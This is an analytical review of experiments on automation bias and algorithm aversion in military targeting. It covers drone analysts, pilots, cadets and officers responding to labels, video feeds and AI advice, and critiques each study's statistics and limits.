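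Even so, the experiment suggests that labels can mislead people who are not in a hurry. Taylor recommends tactics that give police officers more time, but the unaided MITRE analysts had no deadline and took 19 minutes per problem on average, and a suggestion still seems to have pulled them towards agreement.

Confirmation bias can also affect what an analyst does with evidence after interpreting it. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) tested professionals, half of whom had experience of intelligence analysis, on a more complicated case. The beliefs they held when a new piece of evidence arrived significantly affected how they assessed it. *Human Factors of the Confirmation Bias in Intelligence Analysis* (Cook and Smallman, 2008) examined how people select evidence. Participants rated how strongly each piece supported a hypothesis, then picked and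 ranked the four most helpful. They favoured supporting evidence whether they read it as text or saw it in a graphic ordered from least to most supportive, although the graphic reduced the imbalance. An analyst who selects evidence this way while summarising a video may describe every image fairly and still send the commander a one-sided message.

Not all analysts behave this way. In written exercises, 66% of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets weighed the evidence on both sides, and only 19% relied solely on evidence that fitted a hypothesis. But the participants were told which items supported or contradicted each hypothesis. An analyst who weighs evidence well can still mistake a shovel for a rifle and count it as evidence for the wrong hypothesis.

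### When live video crowds out other information

Live video can mislead people even without a label, because it takes up their attention. In *Effects of Real-time Imaging on Decision-Making in a Simulated Incident Command Task* (McGuirl, Sarter and Woods, 2009), eight incident commanders, who direct emergency responses, managed a simulated fire at a petrochemical plant using a live feed that imitated drone video, along with their traditional sources. The situation changed in important ways that other sources reported but the video did not show, and nearly all the commanders missed the changes. They searched for less information and rarely checked one source against another. An earlier version of the study, *Seeing is believing* (2008), adds that they came up with fewer hypotheses about what was happening.

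The researchers conclude that the commanders trusted the video too much. Their evidence is consistent with this, but all eight commanders had the video, so nobody knows how many would have missed the same changes without it. A better test would also deliver some changes by video and others by radio, and switch which changes came by video from one commander to another. The behaviour still resembles that of the commander in the Al-Samouni family's case in Gaza, who acted on a drone image although the ground battalion could have told him more about the house.

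*Close Target Reconnaissance* (Oron-Gilad and Parmet, 2017) compared patrols with and without live video from a robot vehicle. Twenty-two men, one at a time, patrolled a two-kilometre route through an urban training ground, where they met civilians, suspects and improvised bombs. Everyone had a small handheld display with a route map. For one group, it also showed video from the robot, which drove 20 to 50 metres ahead. That group took longer to get their bearings and to respond to threats, especially threats the robot had not shown them. They also reported a heavier workload and more frustration.

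Oron-Gilad and Parmet attributed part of the delay to the novelty of the equipment and the way they had set it up, so practice might reduce it. The result applies most directly to soldiers who receive drone video in the field, because they have to look away from the street to watch it. An analyst at a desk can similarly miss messages in a chat window while watching the video.

More video can help when people's only task is to watch it. *Single versus dual video feed displays for dismounted soldiers*, from the same research group, compared aerial video alone with aerial and ground video together. The participants were 30 former infantry soldiers who had never used such feeds. They identified things and oriented themselves better with both views, according to Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *BGU Researchers Help U.S. Army Improve Intelligence Gathering*. They also generally preferred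 the ground video, which could show them what an overhead camera could not.

### Would drone analysts behave the same way?

A label should have more influence when the picture is less clear, and drone pictures can be very unclear. For *Person identification from aerial footage by a remote-controlled drone* (2017), Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues filmed a university football match from a small drone that flew no higher than 15 metres. Sixty people who did not know the players judged their sex, race and age, half of them from drone stills and half from good photographs. They identified the players' sex correctly 63% of the time from the drone stills and 99% from the photographs. For age, in ten-year bands, the figures were 27% and 46%. All the players were men, but viewers could answer "cannot tell", so the other 37% of answers about sex from the drone stills may include those responses as well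 as mistakes. In another test, only three of seven players recognised themselves in the drone video.

Military drones fly far higher and many have much better cameras, so these percentages do not apply to a Predator. But they show that a viewer can easily follow a person on the screen and still know little about that person's age or sex, which were the facts in dispute in Uruzgan.

Expectations helped some of Bindemann's viewers. Members of the football group, who knew who was likely to be playing, correctly named 36% of the players they knew from the stills, compared with 8% for the players' work colleagues. The teammates may also have known the players' builds better. They still gave a wrong name 27% of the time, so knowing whom to expect did not prevent confident mistakes.

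Together, the experiments make it likely that a wrong label would lead drone viewers to misidentify more civilians, but they give no usable estimate of how many more. Taylor changed the label on an identical scene and tested trained people, but the scene was a confrontation at close range. The MITRE analysts worked with ambiguous aerial data, but the right and wrong hypotheses were tested on different data. Software-generated labels may have a different effect, because people have views about how reliable machines are.

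Nothing in these experiments suggests that skill at a visual task makes people immune to a label, although professional training is the usual reason for expecting drone analysts to do better than experimental subjects. Johnson's police officers made fewer errors than the students (15% compared with 21%) and recognised objects better, but the warning shifted both groups' errors in a similar way. In signal detection terms, training raised sensitivity, but the warning still moved the criterion. At MITRE, analysts with more years of experience were no less prone to the error, although a sample of ten could easily miss a moderate benefit.

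Unlike the participants, drone analysts can zoom in, replay the video and ask a colleague, and they usually have longer than a few seconds. They also work under pressures that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, including fear for soldiers on the ground and the opinions of higher-ranking colleagues. A drone crew can ask where a label came from, whereas the officers in Taylor's simulator could not ask the dispatcher who had seen the gun. But asking helps only if the answer can change what the crew reports, and in Uruzgan the crew did not pass on even a doubt that the analysts had volunteered.

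## Experiments on automated cues and machine advice

In a simulator study of airline pilots, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) found that three out of four crews followed an automated checklist and shut down the wrong engine, compared with one out of four crews using a paper checklist. The result, published in *Electronic Checklists*, is often cited in writing on automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues report it as 75% of pilots with the automated checklist and 25% with the traditional one.

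### The wrong engine

In *Electronic checklists*, Degani and Palmer (1991) compared three kinds of checklist in a simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center. Twelve two-person crews from one airline flew the same flights, with four crews randomly assigned to each checklist. One group read the steps from paper. The second had to touch every item on a screen, and the computer then checked whether the crew had completed it. The third had an electronic list that checked about 70% of the items and turned the completed ones green without pilot input.

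Segal (1994), in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*, describes the last flight. Just after take-off, an "Engine Fire" warning came on for nine seconds. Both engines lost power, the right one much more than the left. One crew with the paper checklist, two with the touch-screen list and three with the automatic list shut down an engine. Mosier's team counted this as an error because the main problem was in the right engine, so a crew that shut down the left one was giving up the better engine. One of the crews with the automatic list restarted its engine at once, and all twelve crews landed safely.

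These numbers are too small to support the conclusions that later writers have drawn from them. If the checklist made no difference, and four of the eight crews in the paper and automatic groups would have shut down an engine anyway, random assignment would still split those four at least three to one, in either direction, in 34 of 70 possible ways, or about half the time.

It is also unclear whether any crew obeyed a wrong instruction. Jovchevski and colleagues write that the checklist advised pilots to shut down the wrong engine, whereas Segal describes a brief fire warning that every crew received and checklists that tracked which steps were complete. In their own conclusion, Mosier and her co-authors suggest that an automatic checklist encourages crews to learn the state of the aircraft from the list instead of from the aircraft, and so discourages them from gathering information. The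 crews did discuss fewer pieces of information when the checklist was more automated.

An experienced pilot in the cockpit nevertheless gave the crews with the automatic list the highest marks for communication and decision-making, 4.3 out of 5 against about 3.9 for the paper crews. Segal thought the rating scales were poor, and two other pilots who rated the videos did not confirm the ranking. Still, a supervisor who judges a team by how smoothly it works may not notice that it has stopped checking.

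Skitka's flight simulation with 80 students gives firmer numbers. Each student responded to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

On average, the students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a correct gauge was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They still gave more correct responses overall (88.7 compared with 83.7) because the aid helped them with the other 88 events.

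On average, correct advice raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points, and an error by the aid lowered it by about 50. By a rough calculation, an aid that was wrong about more than one event in five would do more harm than good if people treated it in the same way. This assumes that all mistakes matter equally. If following a wrong instruction could kill someone and missing a gauge could not, the aid would have to be much more accurate.

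### A mark on a picture

Skitka's students could settle any doubt about the automated advice by looking at a gauge, but a viewer who doubts a box drawn around a blurred figure in drone footage can only look at the same blurred figure again.

Yeh and Wickens (2001), in *Display Signaling in Augmented Reality*, had people fly a simulated unmanned aircraft and search for targets camouflaged in the terrain. Cues showed them where to look for some of the targets. The cues helped participants find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Even a correct cue can have this effect, so a box around a truck could make a drone analyst less likely to notice a child by the wall. The title of *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023), an experiment on imperfect cues in an augmented-reality headset, describes a similar trade-off.

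People do not always follow such cues. *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) reports three experiments in which nearly 275 students looked at photographs of terrain and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was in them. The students said they thought more highly of an automated aid than of a human one. But when they had to decide, they tended to rely on themselves, and they were more likely to neglect useful help from the machine than from a person. The researchers' explanation is that people expect automation to be nearly perfect, so they notice its mistakes and lose more trust in it than they would in a colleague who made the same mistakes.

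That result is an example of algorithm aversion, and it came from a task quite close to looking for fighters in aerial images. The general claim that people trust machines too much is therefore wrong, or at least incomplete. Trust seems to depend heavily on whether people have seen the machine fail and on how it fails.

### False alarms and misses

If an analyst trusts a program that marks weapons, its false alarms lead to commission errors and its misses lead to omission errors. The effects can be quite different over weeks of use, because the analyst learns from the program's mistakes.

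Dixon and Wickens, in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, studied how people operating a simulated drone under a heavy workload respond to an automated aid that makes mistakes. Their model distinguishes compliance, which is responding when the aid raises an alarm, from reliance, which has a narrower meaning than usual here: continuing with other work while the aid is silent. Frequent false alarms weaken compliance, so operators respond late or not at all, even to a true alarm. Frequent misses weaken reliance, so operators keep checking the raw information themselves. This helps them catch what the aid misses but leaves less time for other tasks.

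In *Examining Single- and Multiple-Process Theories of Trust in Automation*, Rice (2009) had participants look for enemy targets in aerial photographs while an aid gave a recommendation about each one. Rice varied how often the aid was wrong and which kind of error it tended to make. A single level of trust that rises and falls with the aid's overall accuracy could not explain the results. People may therefore respond differently to two aids that are both right 80% of the time but tend to make different kinds of error.

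The two habits are not fully independent, though. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that false alarms damaged both, whereas misses seemed to affect only reliance. This is probably because operators notice false alarms, which interrupt them needlessly, but may not notice a miss.

This makes it hard to choose a threshold for targeting software. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 1,000 people in view carry rifles, and a program draws boxes around 90% of them and 5% of everyone else, so 18 boxes are correct and 49 are wrong. An analyst who learns that most boxes are wrong will start to discount them, which protects unarmed people from the program's errors. But if most warnings from software designed to detect children near a target were wrong, a crew would learn to dismiss them, including the correct ones. Raising the threshold would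 make each warning more believable, but the software would miss more children, and a crew that took the absence of a warning to mean that no children were present would not look for them.

Rice and Geels-Blair (2010) found that one unreliable aid can lower people's trust in a reliable aid within the same system. An analyst annoyed by an unreliable vehicle detector might therefore also ignore a reliable detector of people on the same display.

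Researchers are still studying the difference between the two kinds of error. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, examine how an aid's tendency to make one kind affects users when it helps them avoid collisions in a simulated drone task. They look at both trust and behaviour, which is useful because people's trust in an aid does not always match how they use it. Skitka's students underestimated their aid but still followed its wrong instructions, while Dzindolet's thought highly of theirs but neglected it. Avoiding a collision differs from identifying a person, however, because an operator can compare two flight paths and soon learns whether the drones collided.

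### A robot's opinion on whether to fire

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond to a machine's advice when they can't find out whether it is right. Before a simulated drone mission, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. A robot introduced itself as a partner that could process such images but could make mistakes, and said the final decisions were up to the participant.

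Each of the 12 rounds began with eight grey aerial pictures of buildings, shown for 650 milliseconds each. Four carried a tick, meaning enemies, and four carried a tilde (~), meaning civilians. One of the pictures then reappeared without its symbol. The participant had to say which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

Next, the robot said whether it agreed. It was programmed to agree in half of the rounds, regardless of whether the participant was right. The participant then chose again and gave a second confidence rating. The robot again said whether it agreed, and the participant decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw. Participants never learned whether their answers were correct.

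In the first experiment, with 135 students, first choices were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their final answers were right 53.8% of the time. When it agreed, they almost always kept their answer. UC Merced's announcement of the results, *Study* (2024), reports that accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50% but doesn't mention that the lower figure applies only to rounds in which the robot disagreed. If first choices were equally accurate whether or not the robot agreed, overall accuracy fell to about 63%.

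Participants also became more confident, by an average of 16 points, when the robot agreed with their first choice. Its agreement was no evidence that they were right, because it was just as likely to agree with a wrong answer. A commander who hears that an analyst and the software both identified a man as armed could likewise become too confident if nobody knows how accurate the software is.

Participants followed the robot selectively. They were more likely to change a wrong first answer than a right one, and less likely to change answers they had felt more confident about. They were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". This gives some reason to hope that people resist bad advice to kill more than bad advice to hold fire, though no lives were at stake in these decisions.

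### How far the robot experiment can be trusted

The common criticism that the participants were students applies only to the first experiment. The second used 423 American adults recruited online, with an average age of 42. They changed their answers in 67.3% of the rounds in which the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those rounds fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. This larger, older sample only partly addresses the criticism, because neither group was chosen for military experience or skill at reading images.

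Holbrook and colleagues also tested whether a life-sized talking robot has a social influence that a box on a screen lacks. One version of the second experiment used a plain machine that gave its identifications in a text box and did not react to participants' choices. When it disagreed with them, participants changed their answers in 65.1% of cases, only slightly less often than with the human-like robot (67.9%).

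The artificial task is a more serious limitation. Participants had to remember a symbol that had flashed past and couldn't look again, which gave them good reason to welcome a second opinion. A drone analyst interprets imagery that is usually still on the screen or can be replayed. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble military procedures. They made it difficult on purpose, so that participants would be unsure, and neither 58% nor 67% is a sound estimate of how often a drone crew would defer to software.

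Holbrook's participants received no feedback, which helped keep them from discovering that the robot was useless and probably made its influence larger. Drone analysts also seldom learn whether they were right, so the experiment resembles their work in this respect. Dzindolet argues that people neglect automated aids because they notice the machine's mistakes, and Holbrook's participants had no obvious mistakes to notice.

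Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have realised that something was wrong with a robot that disagreed with them half the time. If a person is right 72% of the time and an adviser is independently right with probability *q*, they will disagree with probability 0.72(1 − *q*) + 0.28*q*. This equals one half only if *q* is one half, so a participant who knew their own accuracy could eventually have worked out that the robot was guessing. But 12 rounds are far too few for this. Two partners who were each right 72% of the time would disagree in about five of the 12, which nobody could distinguish from the robot's six.

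Following the robot's random advice counts as automation bias, because someone who does better than chance should give such advice no weight. But the participants did not know how accurate the robot was. In the second experiment they rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Switching made sense if they believed the robot was better, and their mistake was believing this with almost no evidence. This fits the explanation of automation bias as misplaced trust, whereas Skitka's students, who had accurate gauges in front of them, fit the explanation that people fail to check.

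The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison. A confident stranger might have changed just as many minds, in which case the results would show the effect of advice in general. They would still matter for targeting software, which can give the same poor advice to many analysts at once.

### Experts reading images with AI

Medical experts who interpret images are a closer match for drone analysts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. In each session, half of the images had a time limit.

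The experts did better overall with the AI, but its wrong advice overturned estimates they had got right on their own at a rate of about 7%. Rosbach and colleagues note that studies in other medical fields report rates of 6% to 11%. These rates can't be compared with Holbrook's much higher figures, because Holbrook counted how often people changed their minds when the robot disagreed. The pathology figure counts only cases in which the expert had been right and the AI was wrong, so it depends on how often the AI makes mistakes. The rate would be close to zero for a nearly perfect AI, even if the experts accepted everything it suggested.

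The order of the sessions is a weakness. The session with the AI always came second, so some correct estimates may have changed only because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice. Giving some of the experts a second session without the AI would have shown how many estimates changed for that reason.

Rosbach and colleagues also looked for anchoring. A common measure in this kind of research is the weight of advice:

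weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first says 30%, sees the AI suggest 50% and settles on 40% has given the advice a weight of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). Using a related statistical model, the researchers found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's first estimate did. They interpret this as anchoring.

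That interpretation is open to doubt. Rosbach and colleagues themselves cite a benchmark by which a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. People typically give advice a weight of only about 0.3. Experts who averaged their own view with that of a helpful AI may have been using it sensibly, and their better overall results support this reading. Showing that they were anchored on the AI's number would require evidence that they gave it more weight than was justified.

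The effect of time pressure is more worrying. Under a time limit, the experts relied more on the AI. Wrong advice overturned correct estimates no more often than it did without the limit, but the resulting errors were larger. Relying more on the AI may still have been reasonable on average, since the experts' own estimates also got worse when they had to hurry. Rosbach and colleagues cite conflicting findings from other studies. Time pressure increased dependence on automation in work by Rice and others (2008) but reduced it in work by Rieger and Manzey (2022). One possible reason is that consulting an aid also takes time, so people in a hurry will skip it if their own judgement is quicker.

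In the pathology study, more experienced experts relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. Relying less helps only when the advice is bad, and studies of other professions do not show a consistent benefit from experience. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and others in which wrong AI advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, and a 1998 study by Mosier and others in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. After long practice with equipment that nearly always works, people may stop checking it, even as they get better at the task itself.

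## Experiments with soldiers, cadets and drone operators

Military training could make people rely on a machine's advice more or less. Officers who expect to fight at high speed may willingly leave some decisions to software, while officers who have learned how software fails may check it more carefully. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested both predictions on cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. To compare the cadets with civilians, they repeated an experiment that two of the researchers had run on the general public in 2022.

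### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the original experiment, in which about 9,000 adults judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. About 1,000 people took part in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The correct answer depended on the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. Participants first practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right.

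Participants then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft in ten more rounds. The aircraft's features were partly hidden, and in the five harder rounds one of the three features was completely hidden. After each answer, a supposed team member usually gave its own identification, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described it either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still undergoing testing and training. They randomized both these versions and whether the advice was right. The "extensively tested" aid was therefore no more accurate than the one described as still in testing, though participants could not know this.

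Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Advice that is right only half the time matches people's answers in about half of the rounds. If participants changed their answers only when the advice differed from them, they did so in about 46% of those cases, compared with 58% and 67% in Holbrook's robot experiments.

Participants who deferred to the AI were not necessarily making a mistake. In the practice rounds, the average participant identified 53% of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance. Someone who is nearly guessing has little to lose by following a system that has supposedly been tested extensively. Participants seem to have taken their own ability into account. Those who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got them all wrong.

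Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on what people already knew about AI. They combined measures of knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index, and estimated how likely people at each level were to change an answer after AI advice. The probability was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose to 25% in the middle and fell to 16% at the top. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

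The curve shows how often people changed their answers, not how often they were wrong to do so. Someone in the middle of the index may have accepted more good corrections as well as more bad ones. In the harder rounds, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice and 4.1 points more often after human advice, so difficulty made them more receptive to advice in general.

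### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations to do the same task, and 236 completed it in return for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. The researchers compared them with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The main comparison used the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer. Cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds (20 of 516), and civilians in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). These percentages understate how often wrong advice misled participants, because the totals include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues also analysed only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, and estimated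 rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4–12.1% and 15.0–21.3%, do not overlap.

The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft compared with 52% for the civilians, so they had less reason to defer to the AI. Suppose everyone believed that the AI was right 70% of the time and made its mistakes independently of theirs. In disagreements, the AI would be right about 68% of the time against a typical civilian, who should therefore switch to its answer, but only about 41% of the time against a typical cadet, who should not. The two groups could therefore behave differently even if they trusted the AI equally and reasoned equally well.

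The researchers adjusted for practice scores, which should remove some of this difference, and the scores did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. But five aircraft are too few to measure a person's skill precisely, so the adjustment is probably incomplete.

Cadets also changed their answers less often in general. The article's tables show a rate of 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, while its text gives rates about half as high with a similar gap. Someone who rarely changes an answer will rarely change it to a wrong one, even if they are not good at recognising bad advice.

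### Did the cadets distrust the AI?

The experiment also appears to show a great deal of algorithm aversion. By the researchers' count, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the rounds and civilians in 45.1%. Both groups did this far more often than they followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice.

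The 45% figure is probably a poor measure of aversion. According to the article, the count is limited to easier rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 702 civilians had 3,510 easier rounds, and about 45% of all rounds came with AI advice, which gives about 1,580 easier rounds with advice. The AI should have contradicted the participant in only half of these, or about 790. The published total of 1,592 is about twice that, and the cadets' total of 516 is also about twice as large as it should be. If the totals include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, a cadet who correctly identified an aircraft and kept that answer after the AI confirmed it may have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

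Even when the AI does disagree, participants may keep their own answer for reasons other than distrust. A cadet may think the AI is usually right but be sure they saw a particular wing tip. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. To tell them apart, researchers could ask participants how sure they are before showing them the AI's advice, as Holbrook did, or let them explain why they rejected it.

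The cadets' responses to descriptions of the aid are better evidence of their attitudes. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the survey described the aid as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it described the aid as still being tested. The civilians responded about equally to both descriptions. Whether the aid was an AI or a human made almost no difference to the cadets (6.5% compared with 6.1%). Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible, and Kahn and colleagues take it as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But a reassuring description also made cadets defer more, although the "tested" aid was no more accurate. Operators might similarly trust a targeting system because it did well in tests in one region, then use it in another where it performs poorly.

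In a separate set of questions, cadets were more enthusiastic than civilians about the benefits of AI but also more worried about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, whereas civilians who agreed clearly outnumbered those who disagreed.

West Point teaches cadets about AI and about making decisions in combat, and the researchers suggest that this may explain their better results, though they say the experiment cannot prove it. The cadets all attended one American academy, 72% were men, and they took the survey in 2025. The civilians came from nine countries, 43% were men, and they took it in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI a familiar tool. Kahn and colleagues argue that most people still know too little about AI for the three-year gap to matter, although they accept that it accounts for some of the cadets' greater experience. Testing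 cadets before and after their training would be more informative.

The task also omits much of what makes drone targeting difficult. Participants had three reliable features for telling friends from enemies, but no such guide exists for telling a farmer from a fighter. The experiment also did not measure omission errors, because participants without advice had no chance to reconsider their answers. It therefore cannot show whether cadets would miss a child in a courtyard because the software had not marked one.

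### Approving strikes on a replica system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a more realistic task. The researchers built a close replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting and tested how it affected strike decisions. Two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes in full.

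*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was especially large when the strike was likely to cause a lot of harm to civilians, but more detailed information about the target removed it. A commenter on the Schneier on Security post, citing the article's figures, describes this information as three pieces of source data. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, although he says legal scholars commonly assume that officers will approve whatever the software recommends. He adds that this is a single study with clear limitations.

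The result matters because the participants were military personnel deciding whether to approve an attack, and there were far more of them than in most experiments of this kind. This makes it hard to argue that soldiers automatically prefer a machine's judgement to a person's.

But an officer can prefer human advice and still fail to notice that a target is wrong. To measure that failure, researchers need to include some targets they know are wrong, give participants evidence that could reveal the mistake, and count how many of those strikes the participants still approve. The University of Haifa's project plan, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes a comparison between intelligence from AI and intelligence from human analysts, and the published findings concern the same comparison. Neither the plan nor the abstract mentions including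 wrong targets. As described, the design can show whether people treat AI differently from human analysts, but not whether they would notice mistakes made by either.

This also limits what "no evidence of automation bias" means. If officers approve too many strikes on the advice of human analysts, they could approve somewhat fewer on the advice of software and still approve too many. A preference for human advice counts as algorithm aversion only if the software deserves as much trust as the analysts. Officers have a reason to prefer analysts if they know that analysts can answer questions about a source and the software cannot.

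The gap may have disappeared for either of two reasons when participants received more information. They may have judged each target on the evidence, which fits the abstract's statement that the added features promoted more thoughtful evaluation. Or the extra detail may have made the software seem more trustworthy, so that they approved more strikes on both correct and mistaken targets. A higher approval rate fits both explanations, so to tell them apart, researchers would need to check whether approvals rose more for correct targets than for mistaken ones.

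The greater caution when civilian harm was likely runs against a concern described in the Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, that soldiers who can blame their technology when things go wrong will take less care. But this caution depends on an estimate of how many civilians a strike will harm, and misidentifying civilians as fighters makes that estimate too low, as it did in Uruzgan. An officer who becomes careful only when the estimate shows likely civilian deaths will not be careful in such cases.

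Reluctance may also have less effect if software proposes many more targets. Shereshevsky imagines a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and a system that generates 50 a day. If officers rejected half of the system's proposals, they would still approve 25 a day.

### Shooting with and without labels

Australian researchers tested labels more directly, using video in which software appeared to have marked people and objects. They had recommended better-controlled experiments after an earlier pilot study. In August and September 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recruited 81 trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy, 54 for one round and 27 for another. They published the results in 2026.

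Each participant played a gunner operating a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint, with orders to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. According to the briefing, armed civilians and enemy fighters were both active in the area, so carrying a weapon did not by itself make someone an enemy. Participants could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. They watched short video clips, moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot.

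In one series of clips, a person in military or civilian clothing came out of a cabin, approached a colleague and produced either a rifle or a camera. In the other series, a man or woman walked past a colleague and produced either a gun or a phone. Some clips had correct text labels, some had incorrect ones and some had none. The researchers added the labels, imitating those of a commercial system called Athena AI. They counted it as correct to shoot when the person produced a weapon and to hold fire when the person produced a camera or phone.

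The labels made no significant difference in the first round. The researchers suspected that the footage was so clear that nobody needed labels, so they darkened and blurred it for a second round with new participants. The labels still made no significant difference. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that, in fairly simple situations where people feel confident about what they see, vision AI neither helps nor harms their decisions. They suggest that both fears and hopes about such labels may be premature.

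However, participants often made the wrong decision when the person held a camera. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that participants decided correctly 94% of the time when a uniformed person produced a rifle in a clear clip with an incorrect label. When the person produced a camera instead, this fell to 32%, so about two-thirds of participants would have shot them. In the blurred clips, it fell to 20%. The researchers attribute these errors to the camera's unusual shape.

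Participants shown the camera needed help that a correct label could have provided. Yet for the clear clips, the coefficients in the same model imply that replacing the incorrect label with a correct one would have raised the proportion of correct decisions only from 32% to about 35%. Participants may have ignored the labels because they felt sure they had seen a weapon. The model also assumes that a label has the same kind of effect whatever the person is holding, so it could have missed an effect that occurred mainly with the camera.

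The study found no effect of labels, but it was also too small to rule out effects that would matter in war. In the blurred round, 27 people each watched six clips from each series, making 162 decisions per series, or about 54 per type of label if the researchers divided them evenly. For the cabin clips, the model's estimate of the effect of a correct label has a wide margin of error. If participants would otherwise have been right half the time, a correct label could have lowered that to as little as 39% or raised it to as much as 67%.

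The briefing may have weakened any effect, because it told participants only minutes before the task that labels could be wrong and that AI-assisted target recognition has limits. An operator who has used a reliable system for months may be much less suspicious. Few participants had relevant experience. Of the 81, ten had operated a remote weapon system, in training or on a mission, and four had been in combat.

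### What officers say about trust

Surveys can reach senior officers who have little time for simulations. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the military draws many of its future generals and admirals. Lushenko's article *Trust but Verify*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, gives the sample as nearly 100 usable responses.

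Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled military technology used in a large war against a powerful enemy. Nine features varied randomly across the descriptions, including the system's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians killed and the number of American soldiers saved. After each description, the officer rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

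Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and machines shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering trust to 0.47 at their highest level. International regulation raised trust, while knowing that China or Russia also used the technology made little difference.

Most of these answers suggest that officers would adjust their trust to how well a system works, but some comments suggest a more fixed attitude. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Taken literally, this would be algorithm aversion if the system became good enough. But an officer who says this might still accept nearly every recommendation on a busy night, much as Skitka's students followed an aid they underestimated.

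The descriptions also included the number of civilians the technology had killed. A commander approving a strike has only an estimate, which may be based on the same mistaken identification as the choice of target. The survey can show which qualities officers want in a system, but not whether they would recognise a system that lacks them.

In November 2023, Lushenko gave a similar survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially when those systems contributed greatly to the mission. The caution of the West Point cadets may therefore not be typical of young officers, although the studies measured different things.

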